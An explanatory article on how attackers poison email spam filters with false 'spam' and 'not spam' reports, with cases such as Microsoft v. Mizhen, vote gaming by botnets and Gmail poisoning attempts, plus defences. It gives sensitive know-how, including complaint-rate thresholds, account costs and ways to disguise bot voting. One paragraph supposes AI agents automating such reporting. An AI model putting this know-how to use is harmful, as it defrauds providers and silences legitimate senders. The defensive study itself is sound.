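# False user reports as an attack on spam filters, and how to defend against them

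## How a user's report changes a spam filter

A spam filter is software that an email provider uses to keep unwanted mail out of its users' inboxes. Large providers build their filters partly from users' reports. A user can press "report spam" on an advertisement for counterfeit watches in the inbox, or "not spam" on a letter from the bank in the spam folder. The provider uses these reports to sort later mail, including mail to people who never reported anything. Anyone who controls many accounts can therefore influence other people's inboxes by submitting enough false reports.

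### What the filter computes

Most spam filters are built around a classifier, a program that sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam" using patterns found in labelled examples. The classifier reduces each message to features, measurable facts such as the words it contains, the sites it links to, and the network address of the machine that sent it. For Gmail, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sender's IP address, domains and subdomains, whether a bulk sender authenticates its mail, and input from users.

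In a simple classifier, every feature has a weight, positive if it points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. A message's score is the sum of its features' weights. The provider picks a threshold, and messages that score above it go to the spam folder. Outlook.com works in broadly the same way. According to Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email*, its SmartScreen filter rates each message by the probability that it is junk and stores the rating in the message as a "spam confidence level", which later rules act on.

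A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter treats as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it treats as legitimate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam through. A false positive can do more harm than a false negative, since a job offer in the spam folder may never be read, while an advertisement in the inbox takes a second to delete. False negatives can do the most harm when the message is phishing, which tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or money.

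A user who reports a message as spam claims that the filter missed it (a false negative), while one who reports a message as not spam claims that the filter wrongly marked it as spam (a false positive).

### Why providers need reports

Spam changes faster than a provider's staff can follow it. *The War Against Spam*, a short account from about 2007 by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, observes that the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change hourly. It concludes that a useful learning method has to adapt quickly and from few samples.

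*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) examined a sample of reports from a large email provider and found manual labelling impractical because users reported thousands of different messages every day. Providers have other sources of labels. Microsoft keeps "trap accounts" for which it never requests mail, so whatever arrives there is very likely spam, and it also has a panel of Outlook.com volunteers who classify messages. But trap accounts attract little legitimate mail, and panel members can classify only the mail they receive. Ordinary users are the first to see everything that gets past the filter.

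### From the click to the provider

When a Gmail user presses "Report spam", the message moves to the Spam folder and Google receives a copy that it may analyse. Later mail from the same sender may also go to that user's Spam folder, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. This change to later mail applies only to the user who made the report. Reports affect other users through the copy sent to Google.

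In Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?*, staff at Pobox, an email service that Fastmail later bought, describe what a provider typically extracts from a reported message. The provider takes links and email addresses, which are hard to disguise because they have to work; a checksum of the whole message; and words and phrases, which the Pobox staff considered less reliable. It also records which machine sent the message.

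Yahoo and Outlook.com send copies of reported messages back to senders enrolled in a feedback programme, so that mailing companies can stop emailing people who complained. In organisations that use Outlook, reports go to the organisation's own mailbox, to Microsoft, or to both, depending on the settings.

The provider can use a report as a label for retraining, a vote on a campaign signature, or a complaint against the sender. A single click may do all three. These uses differ considerably in speed and in how much effect one report can have.

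### Reports as labels for retraining

The provider adds the reported message to its training data with the label "spam" or "not spam", and the next round of training adjusts the filter's weights. Taylor and colleagues wrote that Google's rule-learning system relied heavily on users' reports. Google still describes its filtering in similar terms. Kumaran calls it machine learning "powered by user feedback", and a June 2026 version of Google's *Gmail spam and authentication* asks users to mark spam so that Gmail can catch similar messages automatically.

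One label usually moves very little. Take naive Bayes, a classifier common in spam research, in which the weight of a word is roughly

weight = ln (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing the word).

Suppose the training data holds a million spam messages and a million legitimate ones, and a common word appears in 1,000 of each. Its weight is zero. One more spam label on a message with that word raises the weight to ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.001. If a web domain has appeared once in spam and once in legitimate mail, one more spam label raises its weight from zero to ln(2/1), or about 0.69. Designers reduce such jumps by smoothing the counts, but false reports still shift the weights of new senders and rare links more easily than those of common words.

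Retraining is also the slow route. A provider can retrain the classifier in batches or update it continuously as reports come in. Zheleva and colleagues point out that either way, a change may need a significant number of new examples, especially if the existing model was trained on a very large amount of data. The help pages of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo do not give a retraining schedule or the weight of a single report, so an outsider cannot say how many hours this route takes. Providers have a reason to withhold such details. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting the spam folder by score, which would have helped honest users find mistakes, because spammers who test their own messages would have learned too much from it.

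Labels take effect slowly, but their effects are broad. When a label changes a feature's weight, the change affects every message that shares the feature, including unreported messages unrelated to the original one.

### Reports as votes on a campaign signature

Spammers usually send a large number of nearly identical messages, called a campaign. Without retraining, a filter can compute a signature from each reported message and count the reports of messages with the same signature.

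The signature must still match after small edits, because spammers make them on purpose. Zheleva and colleagues used I-Match, which compares the message with a specially built word list and computes a short code from the overlap. Adding a random string or changing the greeting doesn't change the code if the words involved aren't on the list. Their version repeats the procedure with several randomly altered lists, so a single edit is less likely to prevent a match.

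The reports then add up:

score(s) = sum of trust(u) over all trusted users u who reported a message with signature s.

Here trust(u) is the user's trust score, from 0 to 1. If every reporter counts as 1, the signature's score is the number of reporters. Once that score passes a threshold, the filter sends later messages with that signature to spam for everybody.

The system updates the score with each report, so this route can act on the next copy of the message to arrive. The effect of one report depends on how many came before it. If all reports count equally and the score must exceed 20, the first twenty reports block nothing and the twenty-first blocks the campaign across the whole service. A high threshold lets a campaign reach many people before the filter reacts, but a low one lets one person trigger the filter with a handful of accounts.

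Private correspondence is mostly safe from false reports, as Zheleva and colleagues note, because an attacker would have to report the same or a very similar message. Newsletters and mailing lists are vulnerable because anyone can subscribe, receive the same text as every other reader, and report it.

### Reports as complaints against a sender

The complaint rate is the share of a sender's delivered messages that recipients report as spam. It belongs to a domain or an IP address, so it affects everything that sender mails, whatever the content. The large providers do not compute it in the same way:

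- Yahoo counts only messages that reached the inbox. It began showing senders this figure in October 2025, as Spam Resource's *Yahoo Sender Hub now with Insights* (2025) reported.
- Gmail also starts from inbox mail, restricted to "engaged" recipients. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a message that a user rescues with "not spam" counts as if it had gone to the inbox directly.
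- Outlook.com's data service for senders has divided complaints by all recipients of the messages transmitted. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it books each complaint on the day of the click, so that a daily rate can exceed 100 percent.

Suppose a sender transmits 10,000 messages, 6,000 reach the inbox, and 12 recipients complain. Yahoo's method gives a complaint rate of 0.2 percent (12/6,000), and Microsoft's gives 0.12 percent (12/10,000). Gmail's rule also matters for manipulation, because a not-spam report increases the denominator and so lowers the rate.

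The effect of one report on a sender's complaint rate depends on how many of the sender's messages reach inboxes. If a club delivers 1,000 messages to inboxes in a day, one complaint gives it a rate of 0.1 percent, and Google and Yahoo ask senders to stay below that level. A retailer that delivers a million messages to inboxes in a day would need 1,000 complaints to reach the same rate.

Complaint rates affect filtering faster than retraining does. Gmail calculates its spam rate daily, and the effect on delivery is graduated, with no single threshold, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo evaluates mail continuously and may delay messages from domains with many complaints, according to Yahoo's *FAQs*. At Google, according to Taylor and colleagues, reports fed running estimates of each sender's reputation. These estimates could change very quickly in some circumstances,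 and mail from the worst sources went straight to spam. According to the September 2026 version of Microsoft's sender portal, delivery to Outlook.com depends on the sender's reputation. Microsoft's older documentation lists complaints as a reason for blocking an IP address outright.

The two kinds of report may not carry equal weight. Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, said in Twilio's *Ask the Expert* that negative signals, above all spam complaints, tend to count more than positive engagement. This weighting protects users from persistent spammers, but it also makes a sender's reputation easier to damage than to repair.

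A low complaint rate is weak evidence that a sender is clean. Once a filter diverts most of a sender's mail to the spam folder, few people see it in the inbox and can complain, so the rate drops, sometimes to zero. Google warns senders about this effect. Diversion also makes it harder for an innocent sender to recover from false reports, because recovery depends partly on not-spam clicks by people who rarely open the spam folder.

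### Why honest reports are noisy

Even without an attacker, reports are a poor record of what is spam. People press the spam button to leave a mailing list they joined, to get rid of a friend's jokes, or instead of pressing "delete". The Pobox staff noticed this in the messages their users submitted.

Much of the disagreement among honest users is about mail such as newsletters and marketing offers. *Shades of Gray*, a 2014 study of such messages by Isacenkova and Balzarotti, cites an estimate by Hotmail, the predecessor of Outlook.com, that they caused 75 percent of all spam complaints in 2012. It also cites an estimate that a third of users regard such messages as spam, while two thirds are content to receive commercial mail from senders they already know. No single label is correct for both groups. Google's engineers defined spam as anything the user does not want and accepted that bulk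 mail would have to be classified separately for each user.

A burst of spam reports against a newsletter proves little, because it may come from an attack or from a few thousand subscribers who have lost interest. False reports are harder to detect when they target mail that some users want and others consider spam, since such mail also draws honest complaints.

Missing reports cause a different kind of error. Users report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the provider treats the unreported copies as legitimate, most of that spam enters the training data mislabeled. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb in sampling to limit this. They thought the shortage was worse for not-spam reports, because many users rarely check the spam folder. In Zheleva and colleagues' sample, spam reports outnumbered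 not-spam reports by about fifty to one. When honest not-spam reports are that scarce, a fairly small number of false ones can make up most of the evidence about a message.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means corrupting a classifier's training data so that it learns something false. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and rewrites the message until the existing filter lets it pass.

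A seller of fake medicines could try to evade the filter or poison it. To evade it, the seller misspells the product names, pads the text with harmless sentences, and sends test copies to a few accounts to see which folder they reach. This doesn't change the filter, so it helps only the rewritten message. To poison the filter, the seller sends the unaltered message to a large number of accounts under the seller's control, waits for it to reach their spam folders, and presses "not spam" in each. These reports change the filter for every user of the service.

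The distinction matters because a remedy for evasion can make false reports more damaging. Learning quickly from a few fresh examples helps a filter counter evasion, and Google's engineers wanted this for fast-moving campaigns. But the filter then also learns quickly from a few fresh false labels.

Strictly speaking, poisoning refers only to false reports that become training labels. False votes on a signature and false complaints against a sender corrupt a running count without any training, and can take effect sooner. An operator who protects only the training set is still exposed to both.

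False reports can make a filter too lenient or too strict. Spammers can report their own messages as "not spam" so that the filter delivers the rest of the campaign. People who want to silence a legitimate sender can report that sender's mail as spam so that the filter hides it from readers who asked for it.

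## Recorded campaigns of false "not spam" reports

Spammers have good reason to send false "not spam" reports because providers act on honest ones. Mark Risher, then head of anti-spam work at Yahoo, told users that clicking "not spam" sends "a powerful signal to our systems that we've made a mistake". He said Yahoo learned from the click to stop blocking both the sender and similar messages. Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview* reproduces his answer.

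Companies that don't think of themselves as spammers also have this idea. Word to the Wise, a consultancy that helps businesses get their mail delivered, wrote about a client that planned to fix its delivery problems by signing up for hundreds or thousands of webmail accounts, sending its own mail to them, and clicking "not spam" on every message.

In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), most of whom worked at Yahoo's research division, warned that anyone can join services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail, so spammers can create accounts and use them to train the filter in their own favour. They thought that malicious labels might already be present in their own data, which covered 3.2 million messages and 400,000 users of an open email service, but they did not try to identify the users responsible. To measure the damage, they used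 a public collection of email and simulated malicious users who labelled their mail at random.

The best public evidence of real campaigns comes from a lawsuit, a research paper and a blog post by a Google employee. The most recent of the three is the least detailed.

### Microsoft v. Mizhen

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut in the federal court in Seattle, along with several companies and alleged helpers. Mizhen had spent years on ROKSO, a list of known spammers kept by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). Microsoft had already sued Mizhen in 2003 for spamming Hotmail users. Mizhen settled that case by agreeing to pay $2 million and leave Hotmail users alone.

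The fullest descriptions of the new complaint are in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* and in an article by Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*. Put together, they give this sequence of alleged events:

1. The defendants enrolled under false pretences in two free Microsoft services, the Junk E-Mail Reporting Program and Smart Network Data Services. These gave them detailed data about how their own mail was doing at Hotmail.
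2. They hired a team and used software to create millions of Hotmail accounts.
3. They sent their advertisements to these accounts, and Hotmail put the messages in the junk folders.
4. The people they had hired marked the messages as legitimate, moving up to 200,000 a day from junk folders to inboxes.
5. An associate of Mizhen contacted Microsoft and argued that the mail could not be spam, because Microsoft's own statistics showed people moving it to their inboxes.
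6. Microsoft believed the associate and unblocked the mail, which then went to real Hotmail users in large quantities.

In Microsoft's statement, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, John Scarrow, the company's general manager of safety services, called this one of the largest spam attacks ever made on Hotmail. Microsoft was well placed to count the accounts and clicks because both were in its own records. Linking them to Mizhen would have needed other evidence, and neither Scarrow nor the press explained what evidence Microsoft had.

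These accounts give only one side's case. They date from the month of the filing, before any court had tested the allegations, and Mizhen did not answer MediaPost's request for comment. They also leave out details an operator would want, such as how long the scheme ran and how much of the spam real users received. The court papers did not specify what the advertisements were for, and a Microsoft lawyer told MediaPost only that there were various types.

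Such a scheme can hide its individual accounts by spreading the reports among them. If "millions" means two million accounts, 200,000 clicks a day is one click per account every ten days, so no account would stand out for how often it reported. But honest not-spam reports are so scarce that 200,000 extra ones a day for one group of senders should be visible to anyone who adds up the reports by sender. According to Microsoft, someone did look at the total, but took it for the honest opinion of many recipients.

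It is unclear how far the clicks fooled the filter itself. Scarrow wrote that their purpose was to trick Hotmail into classifying spam as legitimate. But in MediaPost's version, the mail was still blocked when the associate got in touch, and Microsoft then decided to let it through. If that is the whole story, the automatic filter kept blocking the mail and the appeal process failed. An operator who protects the training data should therefore also check what evidence staff use when a blocked sender appeals, since statistics the sender could have manufactured are poor evidence of the sender's honesty.

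Working from published accounts of the case, an anti-spam blogger at Microsoft (2010) wrote that a spammer with thousands of accounts could get a message approved before sending it to the rest of Hotmail. Posing as a good sender in Microsoft's data service might then give the spammer enough time to send a few million messages before Microsoft noticed and shut the operation down. The blogger called this "a whole heck of a lot of manual work" and thought few spammers would take the trouble.

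### Vote gaming at a web mail provider

That expectation made sense as long as people had to do the clicking. A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who had automated it. Two of its four authors had also worked on the 2009 paper that warned of malicious accounts. This time they had four months of users' real "spam" and "not spam" votes, from what they call only a large web mail provider.

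Ramachandran and colleagues found that spammers were using bots, programs that carry out commands automatically, to control many compromised webmail accounts, which outsiders had taken over from their owners. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. The researchers named this practice a vote gaming attack.

The votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers' IP addresses could keep sending for longer. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011), a doctoral thesis that includes the same research, puts spam at 90 percent of all email at the time and attributes over 90 percent of that spam to botnets, networks of computers that criminals control without their owners' knowledge. The extra sending time helped the spammers because a provider can refuse everything one of these machines sends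 once it recognises the machine as a source of spam. To deal with this problem, spammers also looked up addresses on the public blacklists of known spam sources and sent mail from blocks of addresses they had hijacked, according to the thesis.

A simplified example shows how false votes can keep a spammer's address in use. Suppose a provider judges each address by the share of reports about its mail that are not-spam reports. An infected computer sends a batch of spam, which draws 50 honest spam reports and one mistaken not-spam report. The share is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and the provider blocks the address. If the spammer had included 50 compromised accounts among the recipients and a bot had voted "not spam" from each, the share would be 51/101, slightly over half, and the address would look like that of a newsletter that only some recipients want. Real providers use many more signals,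 so 50 votes would usually achieve less.

The spammer must first deliver the spam to the accounts that will vote "not spam", because users can only vote on mail they have received. The provider therefore has a record of which accounts received a campaign, which of them voted for it, and whether the same accounts voted for the previous one.

A single "not spam" vote on a spam message is little evidence that the account is compromised, since honest users cast such votes too. Analysts at Exchange Hosted Services, a Microsoft filtering service, checked users' "not spam" submissions by hand. Most of the messages were spam, according to Microsoft's comments on the Risher interview. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore needed a pattern across many accounts, and the clustering method they developed identified 1.1 million potentially compromised ones.

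The study is better evidence than the lawsuit that such attacks happened on a large scale, because it rests on a provider's voting records and the researchers were not trying to win a case. It is weaker evidence of who the attackers were. The word "potentially" matters because voting records can show that a group of accounts behaves alike but not who opened each one, so some of the 1.1 million may have been fake from the start. The paper's abstract reports that the attack prolonged the life of spammers' addresses, but not by how much.

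### The attempts on Gmail

The next public account came from Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", a kind of poisoning he calls model skewing. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

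Bursztein was reporting what Google saw in its own system, so there is little reason to doubt that the four attempts happened. But the post is an overview for a general audience and deliberately leaves out technical detail. It doesn't give the number of accounts or reports involved in any of the attempts, explain how Google recognised them as malicious, or specify whether the accounts were fake or stolen. Most importantly, it doesn't give the results. Bursztein calls them "attempts", but some or all of them may have partly succeeded.

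Four is also a minimum, because Google could count only the attempts it recognised, and large bursts of false reports are the easiest to recognise. Google might have missed a group that added a few hundred false reports a day for a year.

Even so, the post answers the Microsoft blogger's question of whether spammers would bother with such campaigns. They were still running them more than seven years after the Mizhen lawsuit, several times within one winter, at one of the world's largest providers. Operators should plan for regular campaigns. Bursztein did, and his advice included preventing any small group of users from supplying a large part of the training data.

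### Fake accounts and hijacked accounts

The Mizhen complaint describes accounts that the defendants created, while Ramachandran and colleagues describe accounts that spammers had taken over. Whether attackers create accounts or take them over affects what an attack costs and which traces it leaves.

Fake accounts were cheap. According to Claburn, Microsoft alleged in its complaint that one defendant supplied verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, two million accounts would cost $30,000. A spammer with software to fill in the sign-up forms could pay even less. The main obstacle was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. DeCaptcher.com offered to solve these for as little as $2 per thousand, so two million would cost $4,000.

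This trade was already established by then. According to *BotGraph*, a paper on detecting spam botnets, the first reports of mass sign-ups date from the summer of 2007, when bots opened millions of accounts at the major providers in a short time. The bots sent each CAPTCHA to low-paid workers, or to a website the spammer controlled, and received the answer in time to complete the form. Taylor and colleagues saw the same thing at Google. Some of the people solving the CAPTCHAs did not know they were helping a spammer, because they were only trying to get access to something else, often something dubious.

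Limiting how much each account or IP address can do can increase demand for both, because attackers need more of them to get past the limit. Bursztein considers such limits a major reason for the growth of black-market forums where people buy and sell accounts and IP addresses. Capping the number of reports that count from each user would also increase demand for accounts. The cap would make an attack more expensive, but at $15 per thousand accounts the extra expense is small.

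A fake account can be given away by its lack of history. It may be one of thousands created in the same week, it has no correspondents, and it receives little mail apart from the messages it reports as "not spam". An attacker can disguise this by letting the accounts age for some months and having them write to each other. That takes time and work, and the provider may find and close the accounts before the attacker has used them.

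A hijacked account has years of ordinary mail and a real owner who still uses it, so a filter that gives less weight to reports from new accounts will not discount its reports. To get such accounts, an attacker has to steal passwords or buy stolen ones, and then keep both the owner and the provider from noticing. A password change can end the attacker's access at any moment.

The supply of compromised accounts also depends on how well each provider guards its logins. Google announced in 2013 that it had cut the number of compromised accounts by 99.7 percent since 2011, using a risk analysis with more than 120 variables. Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) found the figure plausible based on its own data, and added that Yahoo had a real problem with compromised accounts. If both judgements were right, the same attack would have been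 much harder at Gmail than at Yahoo.

Virus Bulletin also pointed out a problem with all such figures, which is that an attacker's ideal compromised account is one that nobody notices, including Google. The problem is worse for accounts that only vote. When a hijacked account sends spam, recipients may complain and the owner may get angry replies, but a "not spam" click sends nothing to anyone. At most, the owner might find a strange advertisement in the inbox, and a bot can delete it after voting.

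Providers can detect a hijacked account because the intruder behaves differently from the owner. For example, someone who has never opened the spam folder may start marking advertisements in it as "not spam" every day, or the reports may come from a country where the owner has never logged in. Responding is harder than with a fake account, because closing the account punishes the victim and discarding all its reports loses the owner's honest ones. The provider has to work out when the intruder got in, or at least which sessions were the intruder's.

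### Hired people and bots

The attacker must also decide who does the clicking. At five seconds per message, the alleged 200,000 messages a day in the Mizhen case would take about 278 hours of work, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts. Selecting a whole page of messages and reporting them together would be much faster, but someone would still have to log in to all those accounts. The work must also be repeated every day of the campaign.

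Most of the cost of voting with bots comes at the start. Someone has to write the program, find computers to run it on, and repair it whenever the provider changes its web pages, but another thousand votes cost almost nothing. A spammer who already has a botnet for sending mail can use the same computers to vote, which may be why Ramachandran and colleagues found bots that did both.

People are harder than software to recognise from their clicks because they hesitate, make mistakes and can solve CAPTCHAs. But they need instructions and wages, and they may reveal the scheme. If they work in one office, their accounts may share a few network addresses and stop being active at the same hour every evening. Hiring also creates business relationships that a lawyer can trace. In its complaint, Microsoft named the alleged seller of Hotmail accounts as a defendant alongside Mizhen and also identified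 the CAPTCHA-solving service.

Infected home computers running bots are not in a single office, and their network addresses can look like those of ordinary customers. But the bots are easy to spot if they vote two seconds after each message arrives, in the same order across thousands of accounts. The program's author can easily add random delays. It is harder to disguise which messages the accounts vote for, because the votes only help if they go to the attacker's own mail. The attacker could have each account report unrelated messages too, but those extra reports use up accounts and time without getting any spam delivered. The same constraint applies to hired people and to every type of account.

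### The age of the evidence

The lawsuit dates from 2010, the vote-gaming paper from 2011, and the Gmail attempts from the winter of 2017–2018. Providers have had years since then to change their sign-up checks, their login security and the weight they give to a "not spam" click. The prices are also from 2010, too old to show what a thousand accounts cost now.

The Mizhen scheme, as Microsoft described it, needed a hired team because somebody had to read the screen and press the right button. An AI agent that can operate a web browser can now do that. It could also write believable everyday messages between fake accounts, giving them the history they used to lack. This is an inference from what the software can do, and none of the three cases can confirm it. If it is right, defences that rely on the cost of human labour, or on fake accounts looking empty, are less effective than they were.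 The agent would still need accounts that receive the spam and have to direct its votes to the attacker's mail.

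## False "spam" reports against legitimate senders

Attackers can also use false reports to get wanted mail blocked. They subscribe to a newsletter with accounts they control and report each issue as spam, hoping the provider will start treating the publisher as a spammer. Bursztein calls the general tactic feedback weaponization, which means abusing a service's feedback system to make it classify good content as abusive.

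Someone who uses false spam reports to get a legitimate sender blocked usually gains only from the harm to that sender. The motives are therefore more personal or political than those of spammers, who send false not-spam reports to make money from the spam that gets through. Bursztein lists taking down competitors, taking revenge and covering one's tracks as motives. Another is silencing critics, which was apparently the purpose of a network that Meta found in Vietnam.

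Bursztein's main example is from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Neither example concerns email, where attackers face an extra obstacle because only a message's recipients can report it.

### Proof of receipt

To get a lawyer's private letters blocked, an attacker would have to persuade the lawyer to write to accounts the attacker controls, and each letter would allow one report. Bank statements are nearly as hard to block this way, because the attacker would have to become a customer many times over. Open newsletters lack this protection, and asking new subscribers to click a confirmation link doesn't help, because the attacker can click it too.

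A webmail provider can easily confirm that a user received the message they report, since the spam button acts on a message already in the user's mailbox. Confirming receipt takes more work when complaints arrive by another route. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, for example, asks people who receive abusive mail from an Outlook.com account to forward a complete copy, including the technical headers, to an abuse address. A forwarded copy is only text, which the person forwarding it can change or invent, so Microsoft is right to promise action on "confirmed reports".

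Greenberg and Cheriton (2005), in *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification*, designed a system for confirming such complaints. They wanted to charge senders a small fee, $0.10 in their example, for each unwanted message, so a false complaint would have cost an innocent person money. Their check works as follows:

1. Every mail server keeps a two-week log of the messages it handles. For each message it stores a hash, a short code computed from the date, the recipient, the sender and the route.
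2. When a user complains, the user's provider computes the hash of the reported message and looks for it in the log. If it isn't there, the provider rejects the complaint.
3. If it is there, the provider passes the complaint and the charge to the server that delivered the message. That server checks its own log and does the same, until the complaint reaches the sender's provider.
4. The log also makes it easy to refuse a second complaint about the same message from the same recipient.

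An outsider would have to guess the exact headers of a message to complain about it. A dishonest server on the route could complain about mail it was only supposed to forward, but the sender hears of every complaint and could notice the pattern. The records were small enough to store easily even in 2005. Greenberg and Cheriton estimated that records for 60 million messages, a generous figure for two weeks of traffic at Princeton University, would take up about 3 gigabytes. Checking one complaint took less than a thousandth of a second.

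Tracing a reported message back along its route also protects senders against forgery. An attacker can put a newsletter's domain in the "From" line of a fake message, send it to accounts the attacker owns, and report it as spam. In Greenberg and Cheriton's design, that report leads to the attacker's own provider. A provider that looks only at the "From" line would blame the newsletter, even if the attacker had never joined its list.

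Today's providers rely on authentication for this. The spam rate that Gmail shows to senders covers only messages with a valid DKIM signature, a digital signature that the sender's server adds. Yahoo warns that it includes forged messages in the mail it examines when enforcing its rules on a domain, and tells affected senders to publish a policy asking receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails authentication. However, a person who has received a signed newsletter can send the unaltered message to a hundred other accounts, and the signature can still be valid. A provider should therefore check both that the signature is genuine and that the reported copy came from the sender's usual servers.

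None of this stops an attacker who subscribes to the newsletter and then reports it as spam. In Greenberg and Cheriton's scheme, users cannot complain about mailing lists. Subscribing adds the list to the user's personal list of permitted senders, the provider drops list mail that the user has not permitted, and an unhappy subscriber can only leave. This makes false reports against a list impossible, but it also lets the list's owner fill it with advertisements until the subscribers leave. Greenberg and Cheriton accepted this drawback because leaving was easy. The large providers ask bulk senders to offer one-click unsubscribing, but they still count complaints from people who signed up.

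### Complaint-rate limits at Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com

According to the August 2026 version of its FAQ for senders, Google wants them to keep their complaint rate below 0.1 percent and still sets the limit at 0.3 percent, which they should never reach. If a newsletter delivers 10,000 messages a day to the inboxes that Gmail counts, ten spam reports a day bring its rate to 0.1 percent and 30 bring it to 0.3 percent.

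The attacker may need even fewer false reports, because honest readers complain too. If eight of them report an issue as spam, two false reports are enough to reach 0.1 percent and 22 to reach 0.3 percent. Each provider also calculates its own complaint rate. If 9,000 of the 10,000 messages go to Gmail and 1,000 to Yahoo, three reports are enough to reach 0.3 percent at Yahoo. Providers may ignore rates based on so few messages, but they don't publish a minimum.

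According to Google, spam rates above 0.1 percent already hurt the delivery of bulk mail to Gmail, and rates of 0.3 percent or more hurt it further, but reaching 0.3 percent does not automatically get a sender blocked. The one fixed penalty applies to bulk senders, those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Above 0.3 percent, they lose access to mitigation, Google's term for its help with delivery problems. *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*, a 2026 article by emailexpert, gives a harsher account than Google does, describing 0.3 percent as the level at which Gmail starts rejecting or junking mail.

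That penalty is badly suited to false reports because it takes away the victim's means of appeal when the victim needs it. A bulk sender becomes eligible for help again only after seven consecutive days below 0.3 percent, so an attacker could keep the newsletter ineligible indefinitely with 30 reports on one day of each week, or 1,560 a year. Even if each report needed a new account, a year's accounts would have cost about $23 at the 2010 price for Hotmail accounts that Microsoft alleged in the Mizhen case.

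In practice the attack would take more work than that. Gmail counts only mail to "engaged" recipients, a term Google does not define, so accounts that never open anything may not count. Once an account has reported a sender, Gmail may also put that sender's later mail in the account's spam folder. The attacker would then have to mark the newsletter as not spam before reporting it again from the inbox. Few honest readers do this repeatedly, so the pattern would be easy to recognise.

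False reports against a newsletter can also hurt the sender's other mail. Google warns that a high spam rate affects every type of message from a sender, which would include receipts and password resets. It also combines data from a domain's subdomains when judging whether the domain follows the rules, so moving the newsletter to a separate subdomain may not protect the other mail.

Yahoo's limit is also 0.3 percent. Egressif, a guide to sender requirements last checked in June 2026, and Resend's *How to avoid Yahoo's spam folder* both list it as a rule for all senders. Yahoo does not publish the volume at which it considers someone a bulk sender. Yahoo says that users' votes can damage the reputation of a sender with a good history, but that it does not usually send mail to the spam folder for poor reputation alone. Senders having trouble can ask for a review, after which Yahoo may correct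 their reputation.

Outlook.com has no published complaint limit. Microsoft's rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day, in force since May 2025, concern authentication. In its older *Frequently Asked Questions*, Microsoft calls a complaint rate below 0.3 percent "a good bar to shoot for" and says that a little over 30 percent of sending IP addresses achieve it. That rate can hardly be a strict cut-off, since enforcing it could block nearly 70 percent of the addresses that send mail to Outlook.com.

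Microsoft calculates this rate for each IP address, so false reports against one sender raise the rate for every sender using that address. Small organisations often share an address because they send through a mailing company that puts many customers on one. Some of these details may have changed. According to *The first big SNDS update in years* (Moulene, 2026), Microsoft moved its data service for senders to a new site in June 2026 and altered its complaint reporting.

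The easiest targets are local newspapers, campaign groups and small shops whose mailing lists have a few thousand readers and are open to anyone, because it takes far fewer reports to push them over a limit than it does a large sender. They are also the least likely to notice the attack, since Google may leave data out of its dashboards on days when a sender's volume is low.

### Mass reporting on social platforms

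Social platforms let almost any user report any account, so an attacker doesn't have to get onto a mailing list first. Most of the public evidence about false reports against innocent people also comes from these platforms.

In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass reporting, meaning organised reporting to get an account or post wrongly taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes how the network targeted activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government, filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against them. Its members relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a defence that searched only for newly made fake accounts would have missed the authentic ones.

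Impersonation was among the most common allegations, according to a passage from Meta's full report quoted on Hack Liberty's website. Some members made their own profiles look like an activist's, then reported the activist as the impostor. The network advertised abusive services in its profiles, so some members may have been working for money. The Vietnamese government responded that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim that Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* describes as false.

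Meta could see both the reports and the accounts that sent them, so this is good evidence of coordinated reporting. It is weaker evidence that the method worked, because Gleicher does not say how many activists lost their accounts, and thousands of complaints against one person could mean that Facebook had ignored the first few hundred.

Sellers of account bans provide more evidence of success, though much of it comes from their own advertising. One seller, who used the name War, charged $60 per ban and claimed to have earned more than $10,000 in under a month, according to DIYPhotography's *Instagram fails to protect against a $60 ban-whomever-you-want scam*. War guessed that customers' reasons included grudges, former partners and attempts to ruin a business. ProPublica investigated another seller, known as OBN, who advertised on the messaging app Telegram and promoted software for filing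 false reports.

A victim's testimony is more convincing. For the 2021 investigation that first described War's business, Vice interviewed the owner of an Instagram account called flanvel, who became a target after helping legal cannabis companies recover their own banned accounts. Instagram once restored the account, but it was down again within hours. The attackers had reported it for content about self-harm.

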